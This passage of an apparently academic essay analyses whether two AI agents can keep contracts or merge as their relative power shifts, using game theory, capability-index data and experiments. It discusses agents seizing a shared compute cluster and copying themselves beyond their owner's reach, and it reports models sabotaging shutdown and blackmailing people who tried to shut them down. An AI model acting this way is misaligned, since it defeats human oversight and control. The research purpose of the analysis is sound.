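Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply the legal argument to humans and AIs by proposing that capable AIs have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their proposal relies on ordinary deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and together the deals give both sides a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein don't expect the two sides to sign an agreement not to attack each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to sue in.

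In the simplest model, each side can attack or trade in every round. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and ends the game. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A completed trade gives each side 3, and they can trade again in the next round. After 1,667 rounds of trading, each side has earned more than it would have from a successful attack at the start.

The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds before trade becomes the better choice. That isn't right if the gains stay the same size. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 3 in every round is worth at most 30 in total, however long trading continues. For the total to reach 5,000, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.9994, or the gains would have to grow by about 11 percent a round. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to make both sides much richer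 over time, so their conclusion may still hold, but it requires fast growth in the gains or very little discounting.

Both sides attacking is also an equilibrium in their model, because neither side wants to stay peaceful while the other attacks. They hope that granting the rights early would show AIs that humans intend to cooperate. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose without legal rights. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in today's economy, but he thought that reputation alone works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that strangers need law to build a complex economy.

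Trade can continue even if one side is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires a slower accountant for 300 dollars, because she can earn 500 dollars in that half hour. Humans might similarly maintain the servers of an AI that could do the job better but had more valuable things to do.

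This carries over badly to S and F because it requires that the weaker side doesn't use up the resource the stronger side is shortest of. Humans don't need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can gain by employing humans. But S runs on the same chips as F, and if F can do S's job in half the time, F would rather have the machine hours than S's help. S will still have something to sell only if it has something F can't easily copy, such as private data, loyal customers or access to other systems.

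Salib and Goldstein accept that trade won't restrain an AI so powerful that it could attack with almost no loss to itself and needed nothing from humans. To keep AIs below that level, they would attach duties to AIs' rights, so their legal approach also relies on limiting growth. They might bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, with a penalty that depends on how much closer the improvement had brought them to being ungovernable, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

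There is evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in such cases was about to become many times stronger than the other within months. Repeated dealing protects S only while the future business F would lose is worth more than what F could seize.

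### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

A contract, like a merger, may be easier to agree on before either agent knows which will pull ahead. Forethought illustrates this with the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources and has an even chance of winning a decisive advantage, which would give the winner 10,000 units and leave the loser with 1. If each side's utility is logarithmic, meaning that every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to it, this gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each side 5,000, so both prefer it as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

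However, signing early doesn't make the winner keep its word. Forethought acknowledges that once one side could take almost everything, damage to its reputation may no longer deter it from breaking the agreement.

The same logarithmic utilities that make the deal attractive also weaken this temptation. Going from 5,000 units to 10,000 would raise the winner's utility by only 0.69, while falling to 1 unit would reduce it by 8.5. The winner would therefore keep the deal if trying to take the rest had more than about a 7.5 percent chance of ruining it. But a decisive advantage makes such an attempt nearly safe, so the loser has to keep some means of making it risky.

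Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step and punish small breaches before they become large ones. This would work only if each side could see the other's strength, cared enough about future cooperation, and could not win with a single move. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, helped meet the last condition by keeping both superpowers vulnerable. AI could make this harder if one side can develop the crucial technology in secret.

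The parties could also agree on terms for only the next few years and negotiate again later, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty did by providing for a review after 30 years. Such a contract is easier to sign, but the stronger side will get better terms at the review, and both may race to be stronger by then. S would face the original problem again on the date set for the review.

Each side could also authorize an AI system to retaliate in proportion to any breach, even when retaliating would no longer benefit that side. This would give S the credible threat it otherwise lacks when its share depends on F believing that S would fight. F would have to be able to verify that the system would retaliate, and S would have to accept the damage if the system made a mistake.

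Finally, S and F could jointly build an enforcer strong enough to defeat either of them. Human rivals have never managed this, partly because each would try to capture the enforcer, but Forethought thinks an AI enforcer might be easier to check and harder to corrupt. S and F would then have to agree on the enforcer's goals, verify that it has them, and give it power over them both, which is most of what a merger would require.

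## How fast relative power shifts between AI systems

F's chance of winning a fight over the cluster rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so the two agents need a bond, a limit on F's growth or a merger. If it had risen only to 0.5, they could have found a contract that suited both. The choice between contracts and mergers therefore depends partly on how fast relative power shifts between real AI systems.

The relative power of two AI systems shifts only when the gap between them changes, but most published figures track the best systems rather than the gaps between systems.

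### Progress and gaps

The broadest public measure is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Because the benchmarks overlap in which models they cover, a single fit can compare models that have no test in common. On the current scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

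Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The earlier kind of model had gained 6 points a year. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's trend line predicted about 168 for that date, with about a one-in-twenty chance of a score as high as 174. This is a single data point, but the record rose more in one day than it normally does in four months.

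The same scores show how the gap between two leading developers has changed.

| Date | OpenAI's best model | Anthropic's best model | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 8.4 |
| Mid-2025 | 147.5 | 143.0 | 4.5 |
| End of 2025 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 5.1 |
| Mid-2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | −0.8 |
| 9 November 2026 | 169 | 174 | −5 |

Epoch changed its method before the last row, which moved scores by about one point on average. Over these 22 months the gap swung by about 13 points, or roughly 7 a year, half the pace of the frontier. The gap barely changed in the second half of 2025 and then closed within six months.

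Thirteen reasoning models each set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and the leading developer changed five times. Google led twice, for 16 days and for 23 days, and by mid-2026 it was nearly 8 points behind. The lead has changed at least twice more since then, first to OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra and then back to Anthropic with Fable 5.2. Some of these changes may not be real, because the leaders are often less than a point apart and the margin of error is several points.

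Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by some months. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had a score that the frontier trend had reached about two months earlier. The lag was about seven months for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, and about five for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Given the margin of error on Kimi K3's score alone, its lag could be anywhere from three to seven months.

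Part of this progress comes from larger training runs and part from better algorithms. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of models that Meta had trained by the same recipe with different amounts of computing power. They credited algorithms with any improvement that the extra computing power couldn't explain. They estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though the results for the three families range from no improvement to fiftyfold. A developer that keeps a better algorithm to itself could pull ahead without buying more chips.

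### What widens and narrows the gaps

A lead could grow by itself if the leading AI helps build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI already speeds up the company's work, although it can't yet design and develop its successor on its own. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Stewart (2026) notes in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply.

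Researchers disagree about how much faster this makes progress overall. Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling its pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that staff working about five times faster would be enough, and questions whether the observed gain was really fourfold. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, points out that if half of a team's time goes into work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would only double its output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

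Suppose F's developer doubled its pace to 28 points a year while S's developer stayed at 14. If F and S started level, F would be 14 points ahead after a year, slightly more than the whole swing between OpenAI and Anthropic in the table.

S might not notice in time that F's growth has sped up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, by which point F would be about 3 points ahead. But their method raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations where the pace hadn't changed. If S acted on every alarm, it would sometimes start a fight over a speedup that hadn't happened.

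Evidence from inside the companies could help, but outsiders see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the public evidence as patchy and almost entirely dependent on what companies volunteer. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that it may be difficult to detect an extreme runaway acceleration in advance, or to rule one out.

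Unreleased models add to the uncertainty. A public index can cover only models that outsiders can test, so F could gain months of progress on the day its company switches it to a model already in use internally. Companies could publish other measures, such as pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Anthropic released its record of this loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a month after OpenAI released its own. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two agents with the same loss could have very different chances in a fight.

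Computing power is also distributed unequally. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. An agent with seven times the hardware of another could run about seven times as many copies of the same model, so the two could differ greatly in power.

Other forces narrow the gaps. S's developer can read published research, hire F's engineers, or train S on F's answers (distillation). Thieves can copy a model's weights. The price of a given level of performance also keeps falling quickly, so S can soon afford the performance F had last year. F's developer can slow this down by keeping its methods secret and not selling access to its best model. But it then loses revenue to rivals, who can spend it on chips, so it can probably keep its advantage this way for only a few years unless investors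 are willing to fund it for longer.

So far, the forces that close gaps have kept several developers within months of each other. But people still did most of the research during that period, so it is a weaker guide to what will happen if AI takes over the work.

### From a lead in capability to power

Neither a score nor a lead on the index is a lock-in payoff. The index's formula resembles the one that converts a difference in chess ratings into a chance of winning, but it compares an AI system with a set of test questions rather than with another agent.

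*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents Epoch's newer method, which does give the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. This number is Epoch's confidence in the ranking. If F were only slightly better than S but Epoch had measured both very precisely, Epoch could be 99 percent sure that F was ahead even though a fight between them would be close to even. No published measure gives one AI agent's chance of prevailing over another, so the 0.4 and 0.7 in the running example can't be replaced with real figures.

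Ratios of capability scores don't measure relative power either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares capability scales to degrees Celsius, where 2 degrees isn't twice as hot as 1 because zero is arbitrary. Similarly, a score of 174 doesn't make a model 3 percent more powerful than one with 169. Lock-in payoffs do have a true zero, getting nothing, so it makes sense to call F's 6.3 more than twice S's 2.7.

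Which agent is stronger also depends on the skills a fight requires. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that when GPT-6 Astra first took the overall lead, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. An agent trying to take over a cluster needs software engineering more than mathematics. Benchmarks can also overstate what a model does in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

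On the other hand, a lagging model can do serious damage to a badly defended target. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches their users. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used such fixes to work out how to attack browsers that didn't have them yet. Without human input, it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, but the researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome.

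S's lock-in payoff could therefore jump on the day someone publishes a fix for software that F uses, and fall again when F installs the fix. A shift like this takes hours and doesn't require either agent to improve.

Writers on military strategy ask when a lead becomes a decisive advantage, one that makes the leader almost sure of getting its way against any rival. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that this depends on the size of the gap, not on who first crosses some threshold. A country that develops superintelligence a week before its rival doesn't automatically dominate it. Delaney also defines an overwhelming advantage, which lets the leader win with negligible harm to itself. If F were certain to win, S could still bargain over the surplus of 1. But if F could also win without damage, no contract could offer it more than a fight would.

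Delaney lists several ways in which a weaker country could stop a lead from becoming decisive. It can shield its nuclear weapons from attack, sabotage the leader's data centres, or steal the leader's models and run them itself if it has enough chips. S has rough equivalents. It can keep backups offline, encrypt its data so that its machines are worth less to a thief, and hide some of these defences so that F can't plan around them. Hiding defences also makes it harder for S to show F that an attack would fail, so S may have to reveal some of them for them to deter F.

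Dependence on other people's hardware may be the strongest limit on today's agents. The 6.3 that F can lock in assumes that whoever wins the fight keeps the cluster forever. But the cluster has an owner, who can cut the power or reinstall the machines. If the owner is sure to throw out the winner after nine periods, F's attack is worth

6.3 × (1 − 0.9⁹) = 3.86,

slightly less than the 4 it gets from its 40 percent share. The 60/40 contract then survives F's jump in power. If the owner takes ten periods, the attack is worth 4.10 and F reneges. An F that could copy itself to machines outside the owner's reach would escape this limit, and so would one that could persuade the owner to take its side.

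### Contract length and the pace of change

At the pace since September 2024, the following table shows roughly how much would change during contracts of different lengths.

| Contract length | Rise in the top score | New record models | Changes of leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.002 points | Almost certainly none | Almost certainly none |
| One month | 1.2 points | 0 or 1 | Probably none |
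| One year | 14 points | About 7 | About 3 |
| Five years | 70 points | About 35 | About 15 |

The last row is an extrapolation because the trend is barely two years old. For comparison, the frontier took more than three and a half years to gain the 48 points between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2.

When two deployed agents make a deal that lasts an hour, better models barely shift their relative power, because each agent usually runs the same version throughout. The main risks are sudden changes in access, such as a leaked password. If the deal lasted five years, the companies deploying the agents would probably replace them several times, so the contract would have to bind successors that don't exist yet.

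A short contract helps only if the stakes are short-lived too. If S and F are sharing an hour of computing time, F's future strength is irrelevant. But if either could seize the cluster for good, hourly contracts don't protect S. S still faces the original choice between taking the cluster now and accepting a long series of deals on worsening terms.

Frequent changes of leader make long contracts somewhat safer, but only if the leader's advantage in a fight is small. Suppose two agents alternate as the stronger one each period. They can credibly promise the current leader at most the whole cluster in every period when it leads, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26. If the leader would win a fight with probability 0.55, it could lock in only 4.95 by fighting, and even a 50/50 split would hold. At 0.6 it could lock in 5.4, so it would fight during its first turn in the lead, even though it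 could expect to lead again two periods later.

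## Whether parties break agreements when they gain power

For the cluster, the theory predicts that F will break the 60/40 contract once a fight is worth 6.3 to it and its share is worth only 4, and that S will foresee this and fight first. But if S fights first, nobody can observe whether F would have kept the contract. Most of the evidence from people and states is therefore about early conflict rather than broken agreements.

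### Experiments with people

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had 72 students play a bargaining game in pairs. Each period, the student in F's position proposed how to divide a dollar, and the student in S's position accepted or fought. A fight cost each of them 20 cents, and a lottery then gave one of them the whole dollar in every remaining period. The rising student's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from then on. After each period, the game continued with probability 0.7 for half of the students and 0.3 for the others. This probability has the same effect as a discount factor.

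In the longer games, the declining student could expect about $2.13 from fighting at once and at most $1.56 from peace, so in theory they should have rejected every first offer. In the shorter games, fighting was worth only $0.80, and a first offer of $0.73 should have been enough to prevent a fight.

Once the students had some practice, they rejected 63 percent of first offers in the longer games and 51 percent in the shorter ones. A gap that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 70 cents, of which they rejected 61 percent in the longer games and 35 percent in the shorter ones. In the first half of the sessions, the overall rejection rates were almost equal.

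Tingley also ran the longer game with politics students, some of whom had just heard a lecture on how the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation in repeated games. Those students were no more peaceful than the others. They rejected first offers slightly more often, though the difference was within the margin of error. Understanding the game better seems to have moved people closer to what the theory predicts, which in this game is conflict.

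The results of Tingley's games support the claim that patience makes deals harder to reach when one side is gaining power. They don't show that larger power shifts cause more conflict, because the shift was the same size in every game.

Abbink and colleagues varied the shift in power in a two-stage game with 470 students in Nanjing. At each stage, the rising player divided 10 tokens between the two players. If the declining player fought at either stage, the two competed for all 20 tokens and each lost 5. The declining player would win with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Fighting in the first stage therefore gave the declining player an expected 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens, one more than the rising player could offer at that stage.

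The other versions each changed one feature of this baseline.

| Version of the game | How often the declining player should fight at once | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always | 57% |
| Smaller power shift (0.7 to 0.3) | Never | 41% |
| Rising player can make binding offers | Never | 44% |
| Players can chat first | Always | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | Always | 37% |
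| Fighting costs each player 9 tokens | Never | 27% |
| Fighting costs each player 1 token | Always | 72% |

Wherever the theory predicted a difference from the baseline, the rate of fighting changed in the predicted direction. But the theory predicted that people would either always fight or never fight, and the actual rates were far from both extremes. Low stakes may explain some of this. In the baseline, fighting was worth only one token (about three US cents) more than a first offer of 10 tokens, and the player had to gamble to get it. The rates moved much further apart when the researchers changed the cost of fighting, because that put several tokens at stake.

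The rising players also announced what they planned to offer in the second stage, but they were free to change their minds. These announcements had no detectable effect on whether the declining players fought. In the baseline games that reached the second stage, the rising players offered an average of about half a token out of 10. Such low offers didn't necessarily break an agreement, because the most common first offer was all 10 tokens, and 10 followed by 0 is an even split.

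Free conversation helped more than the announcements did. Some pairs used it to agree on 5 tokens in each stage, which requires the declining player to trust someone who is about to become stronger. Declining players rejected 31 percent of first offers of 5 tokens when they could chat, compared with 66 percent when they couldn't. So some people rely on a promise that the theory treats as worthless. S could rely on F's promise in the same way only if talking to F changes what F later does.

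Binding offers reduced fighting less than conversation did, partly because in 42 percent of cases the rising player offered less than 11 tokens in total, so the declining player could expect more from fighting. Even when the total was 11 or more, declining players fought 32 percent of the time. The rising players earned no more than in the baseline, while the declining players earned 11.8 tokens instead of 10.2. On the cluster, F stands to gain by binding itself to the 60/40 split, but these results suggest that the gain could easily go to S.

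Declining players also sometimes fought in the second stage, when they were weak. They did so in 11 percent of the baseline games that reached it, although fighting was then worth only 1 token and the rising player had never offered less than 3 in total. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these players cared about fairness even at their own expense. This gives a weak party some protection, because a stronger one can't be sure that it will give in, but an S that always chose the higher payoff wouldn't have that protection.

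People also accept the results of lotteries more often than the theory predicts. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment by Kimbrough and others in which players could toss a coin instead of fighting, and the loser was still free to fight. The coin toss reduced conflict, although Dai's example of the two countries and the ten-sided die suggests that it should be useless. In another experiment, players could offer each other payments to avoid a fight, and these helped only when they were binding.

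In a 2025 experiment by Villeval and coauthors, players chose whether to accept the status quo or challenge a rival. They fought most often when economic prospects were declining and least often when they were improving. If AI agents behave similarly, a contract over a growing cluster will be safer than one over a shrinking budget, even if F outgrows S equally fast in both cases.

Cooperation can also speed up the power shift, as when F uses its cluster hours to improve itself. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, registered an experiment on this. In their game, closer economic ties increase the two sides' total wealth but also make the rising side grow faster. The declining side can sometimes impose sanctions. They predict war at a medium level of integration, where the power shift is already large but sanctions are still weak, and peace at a high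 level, because the rising side would then have too much to lose from sanctions.

### The record of states

Abbink and colleagues cite a count by the political scientist Graham Allison, who examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. This count is a poor guide to how often power shifts cause war, because a list of challengers can easily leave out states that grew stronger without challenging anyone, and some of the wars may have had other causes.

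Statistical studies can include the peaceful cases, but they have reached different conclusions. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, found that states often had a preventive motive but that it had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, found that it did have an effect. They argued that a test has to measure what leaders expect, since a state that fears future weakness will act before the balance of power shifts. They used a statistical model to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war. When that chance rose, other states became more likely to start a war against it.

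The theory gives two reasons why the effect may be hard to find. Most shifts should be too small to make the declining side fight, so a study that treats every declining state as having a motive to fight would mix dangerous shifts with many safe ones. A rising state may also avoid gaining power for fear of provoking an attack, as in the cases that Chadefaux and Monteiro discuss. Shifts avoided this way never enter the data.

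Studies of alliances address reneging more directly, because they start with agreements that states signed. In *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun (2007) studied bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. States were more likely to break an alliance opportunistically after a member's international power or political institutions changed, or after a member formed a new alliance with another state. After controlling for these changes, Leeds and Savun found that states broke fewer alliances when they had more to lose by doing so, for example because the alliance was linked to other issues.

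All three kinds of change could affect F. An upgrade changes its power, a new model may decide differently, and a better offer from a third agent could mean F no longer needs S. The finding on linked issues supports the idea that F's other business can act as a bond. But the result on power doesn't quite confirm the theory's prediction about F, because it covers changes in the power of any member. A state may also leave because its ally has become too weak to help, or because it has become too weak to keep its own promise.

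The data also include only alliances that states thought worth signing. If governments avoid agreements that they expect a partner to outgrow, they will break signed alliances less often than they would break alliances in general. The same would happen with AI contracts if S turned down the riskiest ones.

### AI agents

AI agents keep some deals that nobody enforces. The coding agents in *SCARCE* sometimes did so even when this left them worse off. Relative power changed during that game, but in the opposite direction from F's, because the richer agent used up its extra credits.

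In Anthropic's experiment with three copies of one model on a shared server, copies of Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, while copies of older models usually didn't, although all had the same opportunity to take over. How an agent uses sudden power therefore depends heavily on the model. However, the copies started without an agreement, so the first lockout didn't break one.

Wyse and colleagues' board game does include explicit promises, but the board's fixed layout determines which agent has the advantage. None of these three experiments was designed to make one agent steadily stronger after it had signed a contract.

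Simpler algorithms can cooperate without an agreement. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which independent pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. Each program could win customers by undercutting the others, much as F could gain by taking S's hours. Evidence of this cooperation also comes from German petrol stations, which began to use algorithmic pricing in 2017.

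One explanation is that the programs explore too little to find this out, and forcing them to explore more pushes prices back down. Research on trading algorithms suggests a related cause. If an algorithm happens to lose money after an aggressive trade, it may stop trying such trades and never learn that they are usually profitable.

An AI agent can therefore keep a deal simply because it hasn't discovered what it could gain by breaking it. If that is why F has cooperated, even a long record of cooperation should give S little reassurance. An upgrade might lead F to try new strategies just as its chance of winning a fight increases.

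Language models can work out the gain without trying it, but they may miscalculate. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, and other research that disputes whether they have stable preferences. In one test of economic reasoning in strategic settings, the best model of 2024 did only 33 percent better than guessing. Models have improved greatly since, so results from then are a poor guide to current agents. A model may have kept a losing contract out of honesty or because it didn't notice it was losing. If AI agents resemble Tingley's students, better reasoning could make them more likely to fight early.

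### What training hides

Hadfield and Koh describe how developers train models on human ratings or written principles and then add instructions that users usually can't see. An agent's conduct therefore doesn't depend only on its own calculations. If F keeps giving up 60 percent of the hours when it could seize the whole cluster, the most likely reason may be that its developer trained it to keep promises.

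That may be good enough for a company that needs a contract today, since S benefits from F's honesty whatever its source. But the result is weak evidence about the agents in the theory, which keep a contract only while it benefits them, because F may have kept its contract for other reasons.

Obedience can also mislead in the other direction, because an agent that an experimenter has told to get as many hours as possible may break a contract to follow that instruction. The agent has no use for the hours once the experiment ends, so its choice shows how it interprets a role, which may differ from how it would pursue a goal of its own.

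Training can also change more than the developer intends. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, including a suggestion to hire an assassin to deal with marital trouble. If F's developer retrains it to be a better programmer, F's honesty might change as well, and nothing in F's past behaviour would lead S to expect it.

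Training also doesn't reliably make models obedient. In other experiments that Hadfield and Koh mention, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, and a Claude model tended to blackmail people who appeared to be trying to shut it down. These cases don't involve contracts, but they suggest that a model that behaves well in ordinary tests can behave differently when it has more at stake.

Companies may also choose agents that are less committed to agreements. Hadfield and Koh point out that someone who delegates bargaining often does better with an agent that is less eager to reach a deal. If everyone chooses such agents, they may miss deals that would benefit them all. Competition could similarly favour an F that honours contracts only while it benefits from them.

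### Testing the cluster contract

Researchers could have AI agents play the running example. The cluster would produce 100 points per period, and the game would continue after each period with probability 0.9, following Tingley's method. The agents would start under the 60/40 contract. In each period they could keep to it or fight. A fight would destroy a tenth of the remaining output and give the rest to the winner.

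| Version | F's chance of winning, first period and later | What self-interested agents should do |
|---|---|---|
| No power shift | 0.4, then 0.4 | Keep the contract |
| Power shift | 0.4, then 0.7 | S fights at once |
| Power shift, but S can't fight in the first period | 0.4, then 0.7 | F breaks the contract in the second period |
| Power shift, with a program that enforces the split | 0.4, then 0.7 | Keep the contract |
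| Power shift, with one shared score for both agents | 0.4, then 0.7 | Share the cluster peacefully |

The third version is needed to measure reneging, because it lets F break the contract before S has started a fight. In the last version, both agents would receive the same score. This score could use the earlier square-root utilities, with a weight of 0.55 on S. If the agents stayed at peace, this would show that they can act on a common goal while controlling separate machines, but not that an agent with its own goal would agree to adopt the shared one.

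Researchers could distinguish honesty from self-interested calculation by raising F's later chance of winning in small steps. A purely self-interested F should start to break the contract when that chance passes 0.444. An F that keeps its promises unconditionally would never break it. If F disliked breaking its word as much as losing 1, it would break the contract only above about 0.556. This threshold would measure how much F values keeping its word, at least within the game.

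Researchers would need about 160 games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the first two versions in Nanjing (57 percent against 41). AI agents could play that many quickly. But thousands of games between copies of one model would show only how that model behaves, so the researchers would have to use several models and vary the instructions. They would learn most by comparing versions of the same model from before and after its developer trained it to be honest.

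Researchers could also train simpler agents from scratch, rewarding each only for its own points. These agents would have no honesty training to mask the effect of their incentives. But the researchers would have to make them try fighting often enough during training. Otherwise, the agents might keep the contract for the same reason that the pricing programs keep their prices high.

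## Whether two AI agents could carry out a merger

In the last version of the proposed test, researchers would give both agents one shared score. In a real merger, S and F would have to create the shared goal themselves. They would need to work out what each wants, believe each other's account of it, and pass the cluster to a joint agent, J, without giving either a chance to cheat. J would then have to keep the agreed goal while it improved itself, and the companies that own S and F would have to allow all this.

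### Finding the goals

A merger averages two utility functions, but an AI built on a neural network doesn't have a utility function that anyone can easily read. When Dai returned to the subject in 2019, critics objected that an advanced AI might behave as if it were maximising something, yet have that goal encoded in its network in a form that is hard to write down.

Dai replied that the agents wouldn't need to write it down. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, then train a new agent to maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Some agents' goals might be too entangled with the rest of their networks for this, but Dai expected those agents to be outcompeted by AIs with cleanly separable goals, which could merge and cooperate better.

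This assumes that an AI's preferences are consistent enough to average. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger language models have more consistent preferences. The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. These functions fit the choices of larger models better. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples. When these models answered open questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

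The value that models placed on a good usually rose logarithmically with its quantity. This means diminishing returns, so S and F wouldn't need a lottery. But GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, so a short delay now mattered much more than the same delay later. An agent that discounts this way changes its plans as time passes, even when it is alone, and J would inherit the problem unless S and F corrected it first.

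Later experiments found less consistency. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes of the same kind and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with consistent values should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. Across 16 model configurations, the models passed this test in 59.5 percent of cases on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, passed in 80 percent. Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, but all of them were more consistent when they reasoned before answering.

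The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. The models also picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97 percent of the time when they compared them directly. They went wrong when they compared a version with something unrelated, and J would have to make that kind of comparison constantly to trade S's aims against F's.

Some models may not have a single set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models whom a runaway car should hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain how often such cycles occurred. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted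 the choices better. Describing one model's choices took only one ranking, while describing another's took nearly five. If S were like the second model, it would have to decide how to weight its own rankings before it could bargain with F.

A merger is even harder for agents that act for a company or a person, because they also need that party's utility function. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments of what people wanted in flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

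A consistent ranking may also have little to do with how an agent acts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models and correctly predicted about 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if they won. Judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one 51 percent of the time, about what chance would give. Urging the models to try hard raised the corresponding figure to 77 percent. S and F could therefore average two well-fitted rankings and find that the average has little influence on how J runs the cluster.

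There is better evidence that the relevant parts of a network can be isolated than the critics of 2019 might have expected. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of the model Gemma-3-27B that tracks how much it favours a task. By strengthening the activity along this direction for one task and weakening it for another, they could move the chance that the model chose the first task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. But which tasks score highly along the direction depends on the character the model is playing. When the model played its default assistant, harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones, and when the researchers told it to be evil, the order reversed. They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters. If S copied this part of F's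 network, it would know what F values in F's current role but might be wrong about every other role.

Dai's second answer was that agents without separable goals could negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values. Machine-learning researchers already do something similar when they average the parameters of two networks. *Rewarded soups* (2023) trained copies of one base model on different rewards, then averaged their parameters in various proportions. The resulting models came close to the best available compromises between the rewards, so the proportions worked much like the weights in a merged utility function.

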